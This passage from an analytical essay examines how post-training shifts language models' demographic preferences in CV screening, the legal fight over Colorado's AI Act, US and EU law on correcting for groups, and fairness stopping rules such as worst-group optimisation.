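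Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, chose between candidates almost at random. Post-training made the models more consistent and increased the weight they gave to each qualification by 235% to 352%. The advantage for women grew by only 10% to 48%, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank. Much of the change could therefore come from tuned models acting more consistently on leanings that the base models already had, rather than from post-training creating the preference, though applicants are affected either way.

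Bone and colleagues also compared ten pairs of base and post-trained models and found a much smaller shift towards Black and female applicants, of only 1.1 to 1.5 points. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 accounted for almost all of the change on race. Their base versions were 7.1 and 6.5 points less likely to choose Black applicants than white ones. After post-training, Gemma 3 was 0.2 points less likely to choose Black applicants and Granite 4 was 1.0 point more likely. If parity is the standard, post-training corrected these two models by about the right amount.

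The two studies' results may differ because Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race and sex, while Bone and colleagues signalled them through names. An explicit label may bring out what a model has learned about discrimination more strongly than a name does. The studies also tested largely different models. For ordinary CV screening, I would give more weight to the results with names, since CVs usually include a name but rarely state the candidate's race.

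In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developer publishes its training data and the version from each stage of training. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's sex. The odds of a female character rose with each stage of post-training, to 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third.

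If the odds of a worker being a woman became 3.14 times as high, an occupation in which the base model made half of the workers women would rise to 76% women, but one in which it made 2% women would rise only to 6%. A model can therefore add women in every occupation and still leave carpentry almost entirely to men. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a similar pattern for perceived expertise, where tuning generally raised scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged.

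This is good evidence that post-training matters, but the tilt began before post-training. In nearly all of the 84 occupations checked, the base model already showed a higher share of women than the American workforce has. Part of the jump at the first stage may also come from a change in prompt, because the base model couldn't follow instructions and was given a first-person description to continue instead.

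Both Gadhia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues examined the data used in the first stage of Olmo 3's post-training, about 2.1 million examples. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men. A model that copied these proportions would not have shifted so far towards women.

The content of the training examples may matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues found that, among the 110,295 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, those containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. That fits the hiring results, in which disabled candidates fared worst. But this compares only three groups in one dataset, and disability differs from race and sex in many other ways. Testing the explanation would require adding the missing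 examples, retraining the model and checking whether the penalty disappears.

Other explanations remain possible:

- **Inferred merit.** A model may assume that a woman or a Black candidate had to overcome more to get the same qualifications. Wang and colleagues found that tuned models did give these candidates more credit for the same skills. They also penalised them more when the CV showed no work experience, so the inference doesn't always help.
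- **Recognising the test.** Models have probably read about experiments with paired CVs and may respond to what looks like a check for discrimination. This can't explain the stories, where nothing in the prompt suggested a test.
- **Cues in the prompt.** Meta's description of its culture praises diversity. When Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, the tilt remained about as large, so the phrases weren't the cause.

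Post-training often makes models favour women more, has a less consistent effect on racial preferences, and often makes outcomes worse for older applicants. Training for inclusiveness plausibly explains part of this. But the shift against older applicants can't come from too much inclusiveness towards them, and in Olmo's case Bone and colleagues traced it to the same stage that most improved the model's use of qualifications. At least some of these biases are probably side effects of training unrelated to fairness.

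### Removing the tilt

Telling a model to be fair is the easiest remedy, but it is unreliable. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and none worked dependably in realistic settings. An instruction can even strengthen a model's existing bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 14.46% more likely overall to hire women than otherwise identical men. With one prompt meant to reduce bias, the model LLaMA 13B became up to three times as likely to hire women.

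Deleting names from CVs doesn't stop models from favouring one group, because other details reveal a person's group. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black Howard University or Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Their own remedy changes the numbers in the model's internal representation of a CV. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over many texts about men and many about women, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that tracks sex. They did the same for race. While the model reads a new CV, their program moves its position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

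new numbers = old numbers − (position − midpoint) × direction

If texts about men average 2 on the scale for sex and texts about women average 6, the program sets every CV to 4. The developer doesn't need to know which group the model favours, so in principle the method can remove a bias in either direction. A developer who instead adds a fixed bonus for the disadvantaged group has to get its size exactly right and change it whenever the model changes.

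In tests on four open models, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. It also worked when the applicant's college was the only indication of race. The edit reduced general ability only slightly in two models, which lost less than half a point on a broad test of knowledge, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points.

An employer who rents a commercial model can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internals. The edit also removes only the directions that someone has looked for. Karvonen and Marks looked for directions that distinguish men from women and Black applicants from white applicants, so an employer who used their version would have no reason to expect it to help applicants who are disabled or over 45.

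## Whether correcting for a group is itself discrimination

Correcting a model for a group requires knowing who belongs to it. Karvonen and Marks needed texts sorted by race and sex to stop models favouring applicants by race and sex, and Amsterdam needed applicants' nationality to find that its first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often. Some lawyers and officials argue that this attention to race or sex is itself discrimination. The US Justice Department made this argument in court in April 2026, against a Colorado law that required companies to guard against biased AI. The argument is strong against systems that score people differently because of their group, but much weaker against corrections that developers make before a system scores anybody.

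### The case against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a home, a loan or a place in education, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Developers of these systems and the companies using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That included unequal impact as well as unequal treatment, so a company could be liable for unequal results it did not intend.

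Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the Act violated free speech, interfered with trade between states, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, but only on the equal protection claim. The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds governments, not private companies, so the department had to show that the state was responsible for the discrimination. It claimed that the Act both compelled and authorised companies to discriminate.

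The claim about compulsion depends on three premises:

1. A duty to avoid unequal outcomes makes developers attend to people's race or sex.
2. Designing a system with race or sex in view treats people differently because of their race or sex.
3. Such treatment is wrong, and a government may not require it without a compelling reason.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the part of the complaint that supports the first premise. The department reasoned that a system's outputs will inevitably differ between groups, and that companies afraid of liability will adjust their systems until the differences disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance."

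### Does the duty push companies towards quotas?

A company can't check for unequal outcomes without looking at groups, so the first premise is true. But a company can have a duty to look for gaps without having to remove all of them. US law on unintended discrimination, or disparate-impact law, dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required high-school diplomas for jobs that didn't need them. Under this law, an employer may keep a practice that disadvantages a group if the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Colorado's definition likewise covered only "unlawful" differences. A company that found a gap could have complied by showing a good reason for it, or by dropping a feature that predicted little.

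The department's better argument is that the rules give employers an incentive to adjust results by group instead of investigating the cause of a gap. Since 1978, federal guidelines have treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a hiring model invites 50% of men and 38% of women to interview, a ratio of 76%. The employer could spend weeks finding out which features cause the gap and whether they matter for the job, or it could lower the cut-off for women until the model invites 40% of them, which brings the ratio to 80%.

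Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on job discrimination, has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. If a model that scores CVs counts as such a test, Colorado could not have required separate cut-offs, and a company that used them would have replaced one legal risk with a greater one.

If the pressure to even out results alone made Colorado's Act unconstitutional, federal disparate-impact law would be unconstitutional too, because it creates the same pressure. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this possibility in 2009, writing that the federal provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales." The Supreme Court has never adopted that view. In 2015 it allowed disparate-impact claims in housing, while warning that racial targets and quotas could raise constitutional problems. President Trump ordered agencies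 in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but only Congress can repeal the statutes.

### Is collecting data the same as scoring people differently?

Under the second premise, every correction that involves race or sex is the same kind of act. But the corrections described so far differ in whether the finished system uses a person's group to decide about that person, and in who is made worse off.

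| Correction | Does the system use a person's group when it decides? | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring error rates by group | No | Nobody |
| Adding photographs of a scarce group | No | Usually nobody |
| Reweighting existing examples | No, though it may rely less on features linked to the group | People in other groups, through lower accuracy |
| Moving every CV to the midpoint between groups | No | Applicants the model used to favour |
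| Separate cut-offs | Yes | People just below the higher cut-off |
| A bonus for belonging to a group | Yes | People the bonus pushes down the ranking |

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven gave its firefighters written exams for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, and no Black candidate on either exam scored high enough to fill any of the 15 vacancies. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued the city.

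The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. An employer may take race-based action to avoid an unequal result only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. A gap in pass rates was not enough, since the exams were relevant to the job. But the majority added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

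Changing a program's training data is like designing an exam, because nobody has yet passed or failed. If a developer adds photographs of darker-skinned women, the finished program still applies the same calculation to every face. The law professor Pauline Kim makes this argument in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She objects to calling every race-aware step affirmative action, because many such steps only remove a flaw that would have disadvantaged a group. Kim thinks courts should first ask whether a step treats anyone worse because of race, and only then whether it is justified.

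Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that even a system that takes race as an input doesn't always treat people differently in the legal sense. For example, a recent change of address might predict missed loan payments in one group but have no predictive value in another, where more people rent. A model that uses group membership can give the change of address no weight in the second group, and so predict those people's payments more accurately. This position is harder to defend in court, since two applicants with identical records could receive different scores because of race.

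The line between design and decision is less firm than Kim's argument requires. The passage in *Ricci* concerns a statute and did not decide the case, so a court could give it little weight in a constitutional dispute. Developers also retrain systems already in use. A company that sees last month's results by race and then changes the weights is designing next month's test, but also reacting to a racial outcome, as New Haven did. Unlike the company, though, New Haven took promotions away from identifiable people who had earned them.

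A race-neutral procedure can also have a racial purpose. In 2020 Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserved places for the best pupils at each local school. The system never used an applicant's race, but the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, and parents argued that this was the aim. A federal appeals court upheld the system in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting, so it is still an open question whether adopting a race-neutral procedure for a racial purpose is discrimination, for algorithms as well as schools.

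Taken literally, the second premise also implies that efforts to protect the majority are wrong. Gao and colleagues could detect the preference for Black names only by giving models applications that differed in the applicant's race. An employer who wants to remove that preference has to measure it too.

### Is the uncorrected dataset neutral?

A correction can only be said to favour a group relative to a baseline that favours none, and uncorrected datasets rarely provide one. A collection of celebrity faces reflects who becomes famous and whom photographers follow. OpenAI's filters disproportionately removed images of women, though nobody intended this. In Amsterdam, even the answers the model learned from were caseworkers' judgements. A developer who doesn't choose each group's share of the data leaves that choice to whoever collected it.

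In a December 2025 executive order quoted by Cooper and colleagues, Trump accused Colorado of forcing models to produce false results to avoid unequal impact on protected groups. Some corrections do produce false results, such as making a model flag two groups at equal rates when their true rates differ. Other corrections make results more accurate, such as fixing a gender classifier that often misclassifies darker-skinned women.

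The lack of a neutral baseline means that leaving the data alone can't be presumed fair, but it doesn't justify any particular correction. If a dataset under-represents islanders for arbitrary reasons, an arbitrary increase in their share could serve some other group just as badly.

US constitutional law keeps a version of that presumption anyway, because it distinguishes intended from unintended inequality. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a government practice that disadvantages a racial group violates the Equal Protection Clause only if the government meant it to. In 1979 the Court added that the government must have acted because of the effect, not merely despite knowing about it. So an agency can learn that its face-matching program fails one group far more often and leave it alone without violating the Constitution, while an agency that deliberately shifts errors to another group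 invites a legal challenge. The people wrongly matched suffer the same harm in both cases. How convincing the Justice Department's argument is depends largely on whether one accepts this asymmetry. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson opposed it in a 2023 dissent, writing that "deeming race irrelevant in law does not make it so in life." Defenders of the asymmetry think that deliberately sorting people by race is a distinctive wrong, even when the aim is good.

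### What would justify a preference?

The third premise has a moral part and a legal part. On one moral view, nobody should ever be disadvantaged because of race or sex, whatever their group's history. On another, which the legal scholar Owen Fiss set out in 1976, practices are wrong when they keep a disadvantaged group at the bottom, so that objection doesn't apply to a preference that helps such a group. Hellman's test, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), is whether the treatment demeans people by treating them as having lower worth. Paying for extra photographs of islanders demeans nobody, but a chatbot plausibly demeans white people if it refuses to draw them and draws everyone else on request, even though they are not a disadvantaged group.

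The law is clearest for race. A government that classifies people by race must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a classification that is necessary and closely fitted to that interest. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed this test. The universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and their programmes had no end point. The Court also found that race worked against some applicants, citing a finding that Harvard's use of race had cut the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%.

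Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that college admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for the rest. This reasoning applies directly to a model that ranks applicants for a fixed number of jobs, but poorly to a face-matching program, which can become more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for another if someone pays for the data.

The Court left room for remedies. Its past cases had accepted an interest in repairing specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, rather than discrimination by society in general. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang had already proposed justifying algorithmic corrections on this basis. They thought the diversity reasoning used in university admissions was a risky justification, so they relied on government contracting cases, which require the size of a racial remedy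 to match the evidence of discrimination.

In the leading contract case, the Supreme Court in 1989 struck down a Richmond, Virginia, rule that required the city's main construction contractors to pass 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. It did so even though the city was half Black and minority firms had received 0.67% of its main contracts. The Court said Richmond should have compared that figure with minority firms' share of qualified firms, not with the general population, and that nothing tied the 30% requirement to any measured wrong. In effect, the Court treated a remedy as over-correction when it exceeds the discrimination that someone has shown. By that standard, a lender that proved its staff had rejected qualified Black applicants could correct the labels in its training data to the extent of those rejections. Amsterdam's weights would probably have failed, since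 the city could not tell how much of the difference between groups came from biased caseworkers.

Strict scrutiny doesn't cover every group. The Constitution sets a somewhat lower bar for treating people differently by sex, an "exceedingly persuasive" justification, and requires only a rational one for age or disability. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2004 that US employment law lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, and a worker without a disability can't sue under federal disability law for being passed over in favour of a disabled one. Post-trained models were found to penalise two groups, disabled and older applicants. These groups currently have the strongest case for correction in hiring, and the equal-treatment argument has least force for them.

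### The exemption for diversity

The Justice Department's second claim concerned an exemption from Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination. The definition excluded a company's use of a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) described this as an explicit carve-out for discriminatory algorithms.

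That description is broader than the wording. Expanding a pool of applicants can mean advertising a job in more places and still choosing by merit. Federal employment law would also still have applied to the employer, since a state can't exempt anyone from it. But "customer" and "participant" are looser terms. A lender gains customers by approving loans, and a training scheme gains participants by admitting people, so the exemption could have covered decisions about who receives something scarce.

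A state usually isn't responsible for private conduct just because it leaves that conduct legal. The department could answer that Colorado had banned a practice and then allowed it for favoured purposes, and it could cite the Supreme Court's 1967 decision striking down a California measure for encouraging private racial discrimination in housing. Since the Harvard decision, a general appeal to "historical discrimination" is also a weak justification for a racial preference. The exemption was probably easier to attack than the duty of care.

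### Colorado replaces its law

No court has ruled on either claim. Colorado replaced the Act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law removes the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported stronger rules. The new law also drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination and, with it, the disputed exemption.

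What remains is mostly about telling people what happened to them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers must describe the kinds of data they trained a system on and its known limitations. From 1 January 2027, companies that use such a system must:

- tell people beforehand that it will influence the decision;
- explain an unfavourable decision, and the system's part in it, within 30 days;
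- let people correct wrong personal data;
- offer a review by a trained person with the power to overrule the result, where this is commercially reasonable.

These rights help individuals more than groups. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure, but the law doesn't require companies to correct predictions or scores. An applicant also can't tell from an explanation of one refusal that a system refuses one group twice as often as another. Researchers found the biases in hiring models and in Smart Check by comparing many decisions, and Colorado no longer requires companies to do that. Laws against discrimination still apply, but a person has to suspect a pattern before suing over it.

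The lawsuit is still open, but a judge paused it on 27 April and barred the state from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced the Act in the same legislative session. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, though the order's wording isn't limited to one company. xAI must file its request within 28 days of the state adopting final rules. As of 16 November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket listed no such request.

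Those rules were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve more months to comply. If the state adopts the rules in the last days of December, xAI will have until late January to file, so the new law will probably be in force for some time before Colorado can enforce it.

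EPIC expects that some or all of the claims may now be moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide about them. That seems likely for the Justice Department's two claims, because both challenge provisions that no longer exist. xAI could still amend its complaint and argue that the new disclosure duties compel speech.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in federal purchasing

The federal government has also used its purchasing to discourage correction. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers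 may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order binds agencies directly and their suppliers through contracts. If a supplier doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A company that sells nothing to the government has no duties under the order. Trump wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate what private customers buy.

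The order defines DEI to include both "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" and "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs." The first would cover a model that prefers Black or female applicants over others with identical CVs. The second again depends on the choice of baseline. If an image generator shows a narrow range of people by default, widening that range would count as manipulation under the order, but leaving it alone would not, no matter what choices of data and tuning had produced it.

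The order's first example of harm is a major AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Gemini. According to the order, this happened because the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy." Google blamed tuning that failed to exempt cases where showing a range of people was wrong. In both accounts a deliberate correction caused the false pictures, but they differ on whether accuracy was knowingly sacrificed, which affects the remedy. If diversity and accuracy always compete, a developer has to give up diversity. If Google simply applied a rule too widely, it could keep the rule for open requests and drop it for historical ones. OpenAI's 2025 tests, in which a new generator improved on both diversity and accuracy, fit Google's account better.

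In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to put the order into practice. They were to ask every supplier of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures.

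An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about the supplier's hidden instructions to the model, its content filters, its tests for bias, and any changes it made to comply with another government's rules. A developer that adjusted its model for Colorado or the European Union might therefore have to disclose this to a federal customer.

The memo is milder than the order's title suggests. Vought restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", sets no minimum score for models, and suggests paired prompts on political topics as one possible test. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Suppliers can largely comply through disclosure, which is close to what John Carmack recommended after the Gemini episode. Image generators, the source of the order's best-known example, fall outside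 its definition of a language model unless they also answer in text. Agencies need to apply the guidance to those image generators only "where practicable."

### European law asks for correction and limits preference

The European Union starts from the opposite presumption. Article 10 of its AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and public benefits, to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on, which is closer to matching those groups than to matching the census. Providers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for most such systems.

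European privacy law makes the search difficult, because it generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. (Sex and age are not on that list, so a company can check for bias by sex or age under the ordinary rules.) Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since July 2026, creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Act had earlier allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, and the new article extends it to other developers and users of AI. Several safeguards apply:

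- Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task.
- The company must restrict re-use, control who has access and disguise people's identities where possible.
- It may not pass the data to anyone else.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It must record why it needed the data.

These conditions address the fear that a company will collect people's ethnicity for one purpose and use it for another. But they also prevent outside researchers from examining the records themselves. A similar restriction meant that journalists in Amsterdam had to send their tests to officials. Deleting the data is also a problem if a correction doesn't last. Smart Check looked balanced on old applications but not on new ones, so a city that had deleted its data would need to collect more for each check.

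Permission to use ethnicity to detect bias does not extend to favouring people by ethnicity. The limits on favouring a group come from older employment cases, in which the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a preference was proportionate to its aim.

In *Kalanke* (1995), a rule required the city of Bremen to promote the woman whenever a man and a woman were equally qualified and women held fewer than half of the posts at that level. A male candidate for a job in the parks department challenged the rule, and the Court rejected it because the priority was automatic. Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court accepted a similar German rule for promoting teachers. This rule guaranteed each candidate an individual assessment, because a man could still win if something specific to him tipped the balance in his favor. The Court reasoned that men and women with equal qualifications don't always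 have equal chances, since employers may assume, for instance, that women will interrupt their careers. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected as disproportionate a rule that required a Swedish university to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference between them was very large.

The European cases allow a preference to settle a near-tie if someone considers each candidate individually. In the United States, a public employer could do the same by race only if the preference met strict scrutiny. The European test is hard for software to pass, though. A model that scores candidates to a decimal place almost never produces a tie, so someone has to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. If that margin is one point on a scale of 100, the preference rarely matters, but if it is 20 points, the employer will often pass over the better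 candidate, which the Court rejected in *Abrahamsson*.

The unplanned preferences in today's language models would be even harder to justify. The models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured women without any rule limiting the preference to occupations where women were scarce, and no one considered the individual man who lost out. An employer could hardly defend this as positive action, because it never adopted a policy of favouring women and may not know that its software does. Ignorance wouldn't be a defence either, since direct discrimination under EU law doesn't require intent.

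## Principles for deciding where correction should stop

Even where the law lets a developer correct for a group, it rarely specifies how far the correction should go. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several stopping rules, which give very different answers. The table applies five of them to the earlier example, in which a minority makes up 10% of the public and each group's loss is 1 divided by its share of the training data. The total amount of data is fixed.

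| Rule | Minority's share | Minority loss | Majority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| No group worse off than with the matched mix | 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| Lowest average error | 25% | 4 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| Minimum standard: no group's loss above 2.5 | 40% | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Worst-off group | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Two other rules, redress for past exclusion and fidelity to what a user asked for, depend on facts that no loss formula contains.

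### Matching the population

If a dataset's group shares must match the population's, nobody has to judge whose errors matter more, and anyone with a census can check the result. Matching can also be a large improvement. If a minority makes up 10% of the population but only 2% of a scraped dataset, matching cuts its loss from 50 to 10 and raises the majority's loss only from 1.02 to 1.11.

Counting people equally as data does not give them equal service. With the target set at the census figure of 10%, the minority's loss is still nine times the majority's. A defender of that target can argue that a census figure is hard to manipulate, while the best-organised groups would lobby over any other target. That is a reason to fix the target in advance, but a developer could also fix it at 25%, which has a lower average loss.

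### Lowest average error

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for judging by the average. He considered a person who must choose a rule without knowing who they are, with an equal chance of being anyone. If rational, he argued, they would choose the rule with the best average result, because that is also the result they can expect for themselves.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out that a developer can oversample a group without giving its errors extra weight, so giving the minority 25% of the data under this rule isn't favouritism.

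However, very small groups do badly. If the minority were 1% of the public, the rule would give it 9% of the data and a loss of 11. At 0.1% of the public, it would get 3% of the data and a loss of 33, while the majority's loss would be close to 1. Each member of the minority counts fully, but there are too few of them to justify giving the group more data.

A defender of the rule can make this result less severe, because average loss barely changes near its lowest point. In the 10% example, any minority share from 17% to 35% keeps the average within 5% of the minimum. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, many different mixes also came close to the best accuracy. For the group that is 0.1% of the public, accepting a 5% higher average would cut its loss from 33 to about 10. A developer who cares mainly about the average can therefore give small groups a larger share without raising the average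 much.

### The worst-off group

Engineers often credit the worst-off-group rule to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. But he thought they would make the worst possible outcome as good as they could, because the choice would affect their whole lives and they would have no basis for estimating their chances.

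The standard way to train a model by this rule comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The training program keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number that the developer chooses, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
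3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

A group with high losses gains weight until the model improves on it. A developer using ordinary reweighting of examples has to guess the right weights beforehand.

On its own, the method did little for two of the three tasks that Sagawa and colleagues tried. Large models make almost no errors on their training data, so the method, like a fairness penalty, has almost nothing to act on. It worked once the researchers stopped training early or penalised extreme parameter values. The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group, with average accuracy in brackets.

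| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting to equal shares | Training for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Blond or dark hair | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the sentence task, reweighting left the worst-served group slightly worse off than ordinary training did. Sagawa and colleagues think reweighting emphasized the rarest group so much that the other groups did worse.

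The method Sagawa and colleagues used can also over-correct. Models tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples, so they added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples from the group and C is a number they chose. With C at 2, a group with 56 photographs gets an extra 0.27 and a group with 3,600 gets 0.03. The model then did about equally well on each group of bird photographs. With C at 4, it did better on the small groups at the expense of the large ones, which is over-correction by the method's own standard.

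In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) added a safeguard against making some groups worse off without helping any others. They consider only Pareto-efficient models, where no group's loss can be lowered without raising another's, and choose the one with the lowest loss for its worst-off group. Their algorithm trains a model with a given set of group weights and finds the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss so far. It then gives those groups more weight, retrains and keeps the best model.

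They tested this on predicting deaths in intensive care, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 19% with ordinary training, 67% with equal sampling and 73% with their method. Average accuracy fell from 90% with ordinary training to 79% with equal sampling and 76% with their method. Much of the improvement probably came from recognising patients who would die, whom the ordinary model often missed, so it is weak evidence about ethnicity or age. When the researchers also adjusted the model to equalise accuracy, the largest gap between groups shrank from 17 points to 11, but average accuracy dropped another four points and accuracy for the worst-served group did not improve.

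Privacy protections in training tend to make a model less fair, but *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) reports higher worst-group accuracy than other private methods without a loss of overall accuracy. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) found that helping the worst-served group sometimes also brings parity and sometimes doesn't. In the experiments of *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), this approach did better than ordinary sampling on all six measures of unfairness.

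Harsanyi objected that under Rawls's principle the smallest gain to the worst-off outweighs any loss to everyone else. Rawls wrote in a 1974 article that the principle was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients. By "the least advantaged," he also meant the people with the poorest prospects in life, who may not be the people a particular program serves worst.

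Engineers can still defend the rule without relying on Rawls. It makes most sense where an error is serious and people can't avoid the system, as with police face matching, and much less sense for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

### No group worse off

A no-harm rule has clear appeal in medicine, where doctors are supposed to avoid harming one patient to help another. In the 10% example, if the matched mix is the baseline and the amount of data is fixed, the rule forbids any shift from that mix.

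The rule allows the developer to add data. Keeping all the majority's examples and enlarging the dataset by 30% lowers the minority's loss to 2.5 and leaves the majority's at 1.11. The extra data costs money, and collecting it may also harm the minority. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from particular groups can subject them to surveillance or be done without their consent.

The main objection is that the rule protects any baseline, including an unfair one. Small changes in the baseline can also change the answer completely.

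| Baseline | Minority shares the rule allows, without adding data |
|---|---|
| The matched mix | 10% only |
| Last year's system, trained on a matched mix half the size | 5% to 55% |
| An equal split | 50% only |
| A guess made without any data, with a loss of 12 for each group | 8% to 92% |

A promise to do no harm means little until the company names its baseline. Suppose the company has just doubled its dataset and gives the minority 55% of the data. It could truthfully announce that nobody is worse off than last year, even though the majority's loss would be double what it would be under a matched mix of the new size.

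One reply is to choose a baseline that doesn't depend on past decisions. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, use a single model trained on everyone without regard to group. They then train separate models for different groups and require two things:

- No group would get more accurate results from the single shared model.
- No group would get more accurate results from another group's model.

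In an extreme example, the features that predict "yes" in group A predict "no" in group B. A shared model learns the pattern of the slightly larger group, A, and makes errors on 33% of A and 67% of B. Forcing it to be equally accurate for both groups raises A's error rate and lowers B's, both to 50%. Separate models make errors on only 33% of each group.

Separate models can also do harm, because each learns from fewer people. Ustun and colleagues therefore split the population in steps, using sex, age or another attribute, and test each set of models on people left out of the training data. They discard any set that significantly harms a group. In data on sleep apnoea, using two models for six groups raised one group's accuracy by 31 percentage points. Across five datasets, their tests detected no violations by the most careful version of the method.

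That last result is weaker than it sounds for small groups. The method assumes that a set of models is harmless unless there is enough evidence of harm, which a small group rarely provides. The guarantee also covers a group's overall accuracy, not each member's. The system has to know a person's group when it makes a decision, which the law often restricts.

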